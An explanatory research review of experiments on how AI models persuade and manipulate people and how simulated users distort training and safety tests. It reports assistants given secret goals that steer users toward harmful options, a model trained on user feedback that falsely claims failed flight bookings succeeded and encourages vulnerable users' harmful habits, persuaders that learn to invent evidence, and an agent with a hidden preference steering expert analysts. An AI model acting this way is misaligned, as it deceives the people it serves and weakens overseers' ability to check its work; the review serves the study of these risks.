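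A reward model was useful even without personal data. For each turn of the conversation, the AI wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would shift the participant's opinion most. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Predicting how people in general respond therefore increased persuasion far more than having personal data about each of them. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained also needed no profiles of its players.

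However, the AI without personal data still read everything the participant wrote. If she typed "I can't afford higher taxes", the AI learned more about how to argue with her than it would have from her age. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding personal data to what the AI learns from the conversation, which may be much smaller than the total effect of knowing the person.

Supplying many facts was the best strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could.

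Many of the claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A participant who changes her mind because of an invented statistic has been deceived, even if she seems to have been persuaded by reasons. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. One model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive than when it had ordinary instructions to provide information.

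### Why other studies found larger gains

One of the best-known results in favour of personalisation has since weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human without it.

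That comparison changes both the opponent and the personal data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but this was a calculation error, and the correct value is 0.07 (*Author Correction*, 2026). The odds were 49% higher with the data, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. That range includes both a benefit as small as the one in the larger experiments and a very large one.

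The instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its argument carefully. Personal data may be more useful in that situation than in a long conversation where the AI can try many arguments.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found benefits from tailoring adverts and political appeals, written by ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3, to people's personalities and values. In one study, more extraverted participants had a stronger preference for an iPhone advert written for extraverts over one written for introverts. Most of the seven studies, with 1,788 participants in total, similarly compared a message that suits the person with one that suits somebody else. In the two-type example, the right message beats the wrong one by 30 percentage points but beats a single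 message for everyone by only 15. The 15-point gain is the relevant one for a seller who currently sends everyone the same advert.

Many of these studies also asked people how persuasive they found a message, which isn't the same as being persuaded. In a stricter test by Matz and colleagues, each participant saw only one iPhone advert and one speech about climate change. Participants rated the messages more highly when they matched their personality or politics, but did not offer to pay or donate significantly more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings, finding that people rated real Facebook adverts as more persuasive when the text suited their openness to new experiences. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style of asking for charitable donations changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing what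 they gave.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) did measure donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in its second study but not in its first. Appeals written for a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones in both. Such mismatches matter because models often guess wrong about individuals. Suppose people in the two-type example resent the wrong message, and only 5% of them accept it instead of 20%. A model would then have to guess correctly two-thirds of the time to match the results of a single message for everyone.

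*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results may also conflict because studies use personal data in different ways. A list of demographic facts in a prompt may do nothing, while an argument built around someone's children or job might hold their interest. Reviews can't settle the question yet, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

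### How AI beat the experts

If personal data adds so little, something else must make an AI unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments designed to identify it, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which.

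The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants by 5.6 points.

Of these debaters, 43 returned for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their old conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have said at any moment, but they still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds for 54 words. When the AI had to write at roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

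This suggests that the AI had been winning because it supplied more information. Slowing it down cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. If it had been winning because it could tell which argument suited each person, it should have kept some of its lead, since choosing the right argument matters more when there is room for only a few. Its advantage over humans was also significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, including demographic, political and psychological groups.

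People may still differ in which arguments convince them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a larger number of claims makes it more likely that someone hears the one she finds most convincing. This is the chatbot that uses both A and B and doesn't need to know anyone's type. Other explanations are that each claim adds a little, or that people take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. (An AI system could flood the reviewer of its own work with claims in the same way.)

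The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the researchers limited speed and length together. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounts for 89% of the differences in persuasion, but that is a correlation among only 13 groups.

#### Donations

In the last experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group that chatted about something neutral, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

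The researchers did not slow the AI down this time, so it is less clear why it won. They had told it to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Participants rated it above the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, with the largest difference in helping them make a concrete plan to give. As with the debates, there is no evidence here that the AI understood individuals unusually well.

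### Persuading without knowing what someone thinks

A persuader who understands people can work out what they believe and want, then plan what to say to change their decision. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether OpenAI's model o3 could do this. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.)

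In their game, a persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, but the target knows only some. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target currently prefers C and values safety and fast development. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, the target switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals the advantages of B, the target chooses B. Revealing everything fails, so the persuader has to find out what the target knows and values.

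In half of the games, the persuader could see this information from the start. In the other half, it was hidden, and the persuader had to ask or guess. The target in the first experiment was a computer program that answered questions honestly, never volunteered anything, and changed its choice only if the new facts made another proposal better for it. In the second experiment, people played the target using preferences the researchers assigned them. In the third, people used their own. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

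| Target | Human persuader, hidden | o3, hidden | Human persuader, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

When trying to persuade the program, o3 did no better than a persuader who reveals facts at random, unless it could see what the target thought. When trying to persuade people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, even when the targets' preferences were hidden. It found out little about these people. When their assigned preferences were hidden, it averaged fewer than one question every two games and revealed more than twice as many facts as human persuaders did. What it said in those games would have convinced the program only 2% of the time.

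People were easier to persuade for several reasons. They volunteered their preferences, and some probably went along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. In the third experiment, they could also change their minds about what mattered. For example, o3 told one person that tight safety controls often hide problems.

The same table contains the best evidence that knowing someone can make persuasion much more effective. In the third experiment, o3's success rose from 43% to 94% when it could see the target's knowledge and preferences. Unlike age or party, this information concerned the exact choice the target was about to make. In HugAgent, the test that used interviews to predict opinions, personal data also helped when it covered the same topics as the questions.

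But the result comes from just 23 games with hidden preferences and 18 with revealed ones, and it is no longer significant when Moore and colleagues relax their rules for excluding games. In the second experiment, the rise from 51% to 66% was not significant. A real persuader would also have to obtain the information, and o3 was bad at asking for it. They tested the April 2025 version, so newer models may ask better questions.

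### Assistants with a hidden goal

The participants in these experiments talked with someone who openly took a side. An assistant that pretends to be neutral could exploit its users' trust. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 233 people.

Participants read about a hypothetical problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each problem had four possible solutions, one good and three harmful. One harmful tracker looked cheap but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

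All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to help the user. Another had a secret target among the harmful options and earned 100 points if the user ended up preferring it. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In the purchases, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants and in 28% or 36% with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). The list of techniques made no clear difference. Most participants considered the manipulative assistants helpful, although in the purchases 13% of those with the simpler one and 29% of those with the third assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

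Sabour and colleagues gave all three assistants the participant's personality traits and told the manipulative ones to consider the weaknesses that might go with them. Every manipulative assistant had this information, so the trial can't show whether the information helped. It does show that a company can do damage by giving an ordinary chatbot a bad goal, without any special knowledge of psychology.

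The size of the damage is uncertain. Participants chose between unbranded products for an imaginary buyer, so they had no money to lose and no reviews to look up. People would probably check more carefully before buying a tracker for real, but perhaps not before taking an assistant's advice about a friend.

### Doubts about real-world effects

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments. But he argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Researchers pay participants to talk with a chatbot, whereas most voters would ignore one. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The advantage is therefore real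 but modest, since a campaign with $1 million would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people using AI instead of 10,000.

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1% of them stay for a conversation, and a tenth of those, or 100 people, change their minds. Personalising the arguments would add 5 people if it made the conversations 5% more effective, while personalising the first text would add 100 if it doubled the number who stay. *Personalized to Persuade* notes that messages that refer to the recipient's own life can increase attention and interest. Experiments with paid participants miss most of this possible benefit, so they may underestimate what personal data is worth to a campaign.

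Getting people's attention is much less of an obstacle for a company whose assistant they already consult every day, because they bring their decisions to the assistant themselves. Simon's argument is therefore more reassuring about political campaigns than about the owners of popular assistants.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) rates current AI as more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. Linch's definition of persuasion includes mass persuasion and building relationships as well as winning arguments. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, and objects that donations of less than a pound may be a poor guide to larger ones. This is a fair criticism of the donation experiment, since most people would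 think harder about giving away £100.

However, experiments can also underestimate AI, because researchers usually don't let it lie as freely as a criminal would. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts pretended to be a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. They ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. GPT-4o had ranked around the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test where contractors rated its arguments. The forum's users want to hear counterarguments, so the experiment didn't test whether AI can get people's attention, but it did change the minds of real people who weren't paid to take part.

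Persuasion also fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their expert experiments again, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation meant to influence a vote would therefore work best shortly before the election. Persuading someone to buy something needs to work only until they pay, so fading protects consumers much less than it protects voters.

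### Long relationships and detailed records

Someone who talks with the same assistant every day might come to trust it more, and the assistant would learn more about her. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for early signs of this. They had 992 people talk with an AI model on five consecutive days about their relationships. For one group, the model remembered earlier conversations. For another, it had a summary of a long survey about each participant's life and personality. For a third, it had no personal information.

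Participants felt closer to the model and found it more useful each day, equally so in all three groups. After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow its advice than those in the third group, but the gap narrowed considerably over the week. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model which seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the memory of the model that had one was empty on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise may have been the cause.

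The amount of personal information people shared grew faster when the model remembered them than when it didn't. The effect was small and came from an analysis that the team had not planned in advance. If the effect is real, memory could help a company build better profiles even when it doesn't make the assistant's advice more convincing.

The model in this study gave general advice and wasn't used to sell anything or change anyone's vote. Five days is also short compared with the years people may spend with an assistant. Nobody yet knows whether many small pushes from a trusted assistant add up, or whether people start to notice and resist them.

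The personal data in all these experiments was also much poorer than what an email provider or a phone maker has. Most of it was demographic facts, personality scores and survey answers. The 500 survey answers that Peng and colleagues gave their twins did little to predict individual choices, so more data of this kind probably wouldn't help much, but a record of what someone is doing this week might. If Maria's assistant reads in her email that she starts a job across town on Monday, it can bring up a rail pass on Sunday evening, just before she needs one.

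None of these experiments let an AI choose when to try to persuade someone in this way. To measure what such a record adds, researchers would have to give it to one assistant, withhold it from an otherwise identical one, and follow people's real decisions for months. A company that runs a popular assistant could do this with its own users, but outside researchers would need its permission.

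## Do results on simulated people hold for real ones?

Simulated people let manipulators rehearse pitches and safety testers look for manipulation without involving real people. AI developers also train systems on simulated people. For example, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta uses them to teach research agents to work better with people.

All of this depends on whether results on simulated people hold for real ones. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained also worked on real people, though somewhat less well, but it could only place rewards or penalties in simple games. A language model can write anything, so it has far more ways to find a simulator's flaws.

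### How training can exploit a simulator

Suppose an advert for a rail pass has room for ten sentences, each of which either gives a reason to buy or repeats that the pass is great. Each reason adds 2 percentage points to the probability of buying, for both real and simulated customers. Each repetition adds 3 points for simulated customers but nothing for real ones.

| Advert | Gain with simulated customers | Gain with real customers |
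|---|---|---|
| Five reasons, five repetitions | 25 points | 10 points |
| Ten reasons | 20 points | 20 points |
| Ten repetitions | 30 points | 0 points |

A company that starts with the first advert and trains a model against the simulator will end up with the third. Its simulated results will rise from 25 points to 30, while its real results will fall from 10 to 0. Running the simulation more often won't help, because the simulator makes the same mistake every time.

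Now suppose another simulator adds 6 points for a reason and 1 for a repetition. Both numbers are wrong, but training would still produce the advert with ten reasons, which is the best one. When a simulator is used to choose messages, ranking them correctly matters much more than getting the size of each effect right.

Repetition alone can persuade some simulated people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading language models with a deliberately bad persuader that only repeats that a claim is true (or false). They were tested on two kinds of simulated people, both played by ordinary language models. The bad persuader came second of six on one kind and first on the other. In a conversation about internet censorship, a simulated person's belief barely changed when GPT-5 argued (from 0.027 to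 0.030), but rose to 0.92 when the bad persuader repeated its claim. The researchers didn't test this on real people. Repetition may influence them a little too, but it would be very surprising if it worked better on them than arguments from Claude or GPT.

### Training on simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using short descriptions of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model then learned to write more like the winning message. In a version called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

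The instructions told the models to stick to the facts. GPT-4o then checked the messages for deceptive sales claims, or for numbers that were missing from the source. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
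| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The increase is large and clear for Qwen's social media posts but not for Llama's sales pitches, where the untrained model's rate varied between 1.8% and 2.5% when El and Zou repeated the check.

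The side effects also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more contests, but their campaign statements no longer contained more made-up numbers on average. A developer testing whether training will make a model dishonest can therefore get different results with different simulated audiences.

#### Targeting the vulnerable

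In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight for a user and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

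In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and only some of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change.

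No real users took part in the study. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people would reward a chatbot in the same way. This is plausible, because some people like a chatbot that encourages their bad habits. It is less clear that a model could identify these people as easily, since the researchers had planted the clues. Real people may reveal their weaknesses less clearly, though regular users also give a chatbot much more to read.

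#### A simulated juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. A language model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court and has three turns to convince a juror, played by another language model. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence is easy to spot. Its reward is essentially the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

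A stubborn juror starts at 0.1, so the largest possible increase is 0.9. Training raised the average increase from 0.49 to 0.86 for a small model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also got worse at identifying their invented claims when asked whether they were true, so a developer can't rely on asking the model. They invented more claims even in conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which were not part of the training.

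The trained prosecutor used the phrase "I urge you to update your belief". This seems unlikely to sway a human juror, but it may well sway a language model that has to report a number after every turn. So some of the increase from 0.49 to 0.86 is probably specific to the simulated juror. The invented evidence is more worrying, because a human juror who can't check the case file might believe it too.

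Wei and colleagues found that honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief, so persuasion training doesn't have to produce lies. The best compromise combined instructions on acceptable strategies, some training on honest examples and penalties for dishonest strategies. The penalties require a way to detect dishonesty, which is much easier with a fixed list of evidence than in an ordinary sales conversation.

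### When researchers tried it on real people

El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches for 49 products, one written before the model was trained and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience (55.9%).

This is good evidence that a cheap simulated audience can improve real adverts, but it covers one model and one task. The participants weren't spending their own money and didn't have to live with a product that lacked a promised feature. The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair, so a few unusually good pitches could account for much of the result. Because training barely changed how often Llama's pitches were deceptive, the experiment provides little evidence about whether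 lies that work on simulated people work on real ones.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, studied a more benevolent use, persuading residents to evacuate before a wildfire arrives, and got a less reassuring result. They compared a language model on its own, a model that looks up examples from earlier conversations, and a trained program that picks a style of persuasion at each turn based on what the resident has just said. Language models played the residents in one experiment, and people played them in the other.

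| Method | Simulated residents who agreed to leave | Human role-players who agreed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 22 of 27 | 42 of 54 |
| Model with examples | 21 of 27 | 35 of 54 |
| Trained program | 17 of 27 | 44 of 54 |

The trained program was the worst method in simulation and the best with people, even though the overall success rate was about 74% in both experiments. A fire service that relied on the simulation would have rejected it. With people, the trained program beat the plain model by only two conversations, which is too few to show that it is the best method. But the results do show that a simulator may rank methods wrongly even when its overall success rate matches the one for real people.

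Developers sometimes test a trained persuader on a different simulator instead of real people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that its persuader also worked on people simulated by models that weren't used in its training. This makes it less likely that the persuader exploits a quirk of a single model. But language models are trained on similar text in similar ways, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have, such as giving in to repetition.

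### Testing persuaders on simulated people

Before releasing a new model, a tester may want to know how well it can influence people. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 690 situations, including debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, requests for psychological help and everyday favours. One language model plays a client with a detailed profile that the model being tested can't see, and another scores the conversation.

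Han and colleagues tested how realistic the clients are by using real Reddit debates. They removed the last message written by the person who had asked to be challenged, and the simulated client wrote a replacement. The judge scored how persuaded the client seemed, and they compared these scores with whether the real person had changed their mind.

A statistic called AUC measures the match. It is the probability that a randomly chosen debate that changed the person's mind scores higher than one that didn't, so guessing gives 50%. Simulated clients reached 66.9% with a profile of the real person and 60.5% without one. The profile helped, but the simulated clients still got many cases wrong. The judge reached 96.0% when it read the real debates, so it wasn't the main source of error.

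Han and colleagues also had five people write profiles of themselves and debate a language model, then repeated the debates with simulated versions of them. The average persuasion scores were close, at 4.94 out of 9 for the real people and 4.77 for the simulated ones. But across the 50 conversations, the real and simulated scores correlated at only 0.45, so the simulated scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the real ones. This may be enough to compare models over hundreds of conversations, but not to predict how any one person will react.

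The benchmark can also exaggerate the value of personal data. When the persuader could read the client's profile, its persuasion score rose by 18% on average. In the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data made AI only about 5% more persuasive. The difference may arise partly because a simulated client follows the profile as a script, so a persuader who reads it knows exactly what the client will respond to, an advantage nobody has with a real person.

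#### Giving simulated people beliefs

Moore and colleagues tried to build a simulated person who doesn't give in to repetition. They first had people discuss a claim with GPT-5 and report their belief after each of its messages. About half of them hardly changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then partly returned to their original view.

The new simulator keeps a small network of linked beliefs. For example, a person who thinks that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to agree that social media makes people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate claims and estimates how strongly each one supports or undermines a belief in the network. A program adjusts the probabilities, and a language model writes a reply that fits them. The persuader that only repeats itself did very well on ordinary simulated people but came last of six on the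 new simulator.

A simulated person can look much more human without being much more accurate. A language model that judged how human the conversations looked gave the new simulator 81 points out of 100, real people 80 and an ordinary simulated person 65. But when predicting what people ended up believing, the new simulator had an average error of 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary one and 0.151 for using the answers of another person who started with similar beliefs. This comparison covered only one claim and 76 people, so it can't show which simulator is better.

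#### Giving simulated people biases

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, start from equations that psychologists and economists use to describe how people respond to evidence. They built the Old Bailey trials that Wei and colleagues later used for training. One of the equations can be written in terms of odds:

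$$\text{new odds of guilt} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance of guilt, which is odds of 0.25, and then hears evidence with a strength of 4. A juror who updates correctly, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1, ends up with odds of 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a 50% chance of guilt. A juror who underreacts to the evidence, with $\beta$ at 0.5, ends up at 33%. One who gives too little weight to their earlier belief, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, ends up at 67%.

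Large language models could follow such equations when the prompt described them. Small models couldn't until Cheng and colleagues trained them. The training cut their error by 26.5% on values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and settings of similar equations, that they hadn't practised. Small models that had practised persuading a variety of jurors changed their targets' beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that had practised only on perfectly rational jurors, even when the target was GPT-5-mini.

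The jurors were all language models, and the error measures distance from the equation, not from a real person. People's only role was to check the annotations of the evidence. The approach is still promising for safety tests, because a tester can deliberately include simulated people who overreact to evidence without knowing how common such people are in reality. A manipulator can use the same variety to train a persuader that works on more kinds of people.

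### Simulated customers who stay interested

Most comparisons between simulated and real people use volunteers playing a role. A volunteer told to return a pair of shoes, for example, never decides to keep them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these parents, 793 paid.

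Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points and had a language model write the parent's next message. Another language model rated the interest shown in the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The table shows how much the simulated messages overstated interest on average. In a second version, the instructions allowed the simulator to be bored, impatient or uninterested.

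| Simulator | Parents who didn't buy | Parents who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

With ordinary instructions, the simulated parents showed interest where real parents refused. When a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much the service cost. Among parents who didn't buy, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones.

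Chen concludes that better instructions don't solve the problem, because the difference between the two groups hardly changed (0.30 before and 0.29 after). But even a perfect simulator would show such a difference. Suppose half of the parents ask about the price after a pitch and later buy, while the other half refuse. A simulator that doesn't know which parent it is playing should ask about the price half the time. It would then seem too interested when playing parents who refused and not interested enough when playing parents who bought. The second row of the table shows this pattern, so the new instructions may have fixed more than Chen thinks.

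The ordinary simulator overstates parents' interest even in the average over both groups, so the fault is real. The overstatement was much larger after some sales tactics than others. After a pitch, 75% of simulated parents seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. A sales agent trained on this simulator would learn to pitch too often and would annoy real customers. Language models produced all the ratings of interest, though a model from a different company gave similar results.

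### Simulated users in customer service

Two studies compared simulated and human users of AI customer service agents on τ-bench, a widely used test with tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 tasks. The agent solved 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

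Simulated users make the agent's job easier because they are polite, volunteer the details it needs and seldom complain. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues combined several such measures into a score out of 100 for how closely a simulator matches people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When the researchers told one simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Chen's instructions worked better, so such instructions seem to need testing case by case.

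*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator alone can change an agent's success rate by 9 percentage points. The study also tested 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with simulated users ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2%. The averages are close only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

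Some of the mismatch between simulated and real results is due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using five simulated attempts each, and an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. But chance doesn't explain why the simulation was less accurate for some people than for others. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for white speakers of standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American English. The agent also worked less well for the second group.

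### Which use suffers more

A simulator's errors matter least to someone who can quickly check its suggestions on real people. A company can use a simulator to pick ten promising pitches, send each to 1,000 customers and keep the one that sells best. If nine work only on simulated people, the company loses a few sales. It doesn't need to know why a pitch works or whom it harms. El and Zou's experiment suggests that even crude simulated audiences can supply useful candidates. A political campaign has more trouble checking suggestions, because it can't see how people voted and may have only one election to learn from.

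A tester ranking systems, for example to find the most manipulative of five chatbots, also needs only the right order. If simulated people are equally gullible with all five, the ranking is still correct. But the wildfire experiment and the persuader that repeats itself show that a simulator can favour one method over another. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulators, then checking the order with real people on a smaller set of tasks. A tester can do this for manipulation by using hypothetical decisions, as Sabour and colleagues did with their fitness trackers, but this leaves out the situations in which manipulation does the most damage.

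Certifying that a system is safe is much harder, because the tester needs to know how often it will harm real people, including unusual ones. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and it manipulates them in one conversation in ten. If the simulated users include the same share of vulnerable people, a test with 3,000 simulated conversations should find about six cases and would almost certainly find at least one. If only 0.1% of the simulated users are vulnerable, there is a 74% chance that the test finds nothing. The chatbot would then pass, and if a million real users each had one conversation with it, it would manipulate about 2,000 of them.

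Simulated people often give in to pressure more easily than real ones, so safety tests that use them are probably too strict about pressure tactics in sales. But these tests may miss tactics that exploit weaknesses the simulated people lack. For example, the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested made fewer errors of judgement than the people they were meant to copy.

Testers can make failures much easier to find by adding vulnerable simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, but they can add only the weaknesses they think of. A developer who has tested only on simulated people can therefore report the faults they found but can't reliably estimate how many real users the system will manipulate.

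## Can overseers' errors be predicted and prevented?

Choice models can protect overseers only if overseers' errors follow a pattern, a model can predict them for a given person and case, and acting on the prediction reduces them. Evidence for one of these conditions doesn't establish the others, though people often treat it as if it did. For example, knowing that reviewers miss more flaws late in a shift doesn't show which of forty code changes a particular reviewer will get wrong. Even if a model identifies the right one, the reviewer may ignore the warning.

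### An agent with a hidden preference

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. The practitioners analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and advised a fictional farming cooperative whether to expand or end a paid advisory service.

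On the way they had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- Measure output per hectare, or per unit of operating cost.
- Compare the farms' levels of output with statistical adjustments, or compare how output changed over time.
- Estimate the effect on farms that had enrolled, or on all members.
- Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

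Both options were defensible each time. One coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and another decided which one the final recommendation would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

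The analysts went with the agent on 86% of the four choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's support for an option raised the probability that they picked it from 14% to 86%, an effect of 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices depended on the coin. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way however the coin landed, and half of those matched it by luck.

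Both options were defensible, so following the agent was an overseer error only if the analyst would have chosen differently after long reflection. If every analyst would eventually have settled on one option, the coin pointed to the other option half the time, and about 36% of the choices were errors. The true share is lower if some analysts would have remained undecided.

#### Predictable and steerable

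The four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so predicting from the flips produced about half as many errors. The analysis was exploratory, and the 82% figure excludes analysts who proposed a compromise.

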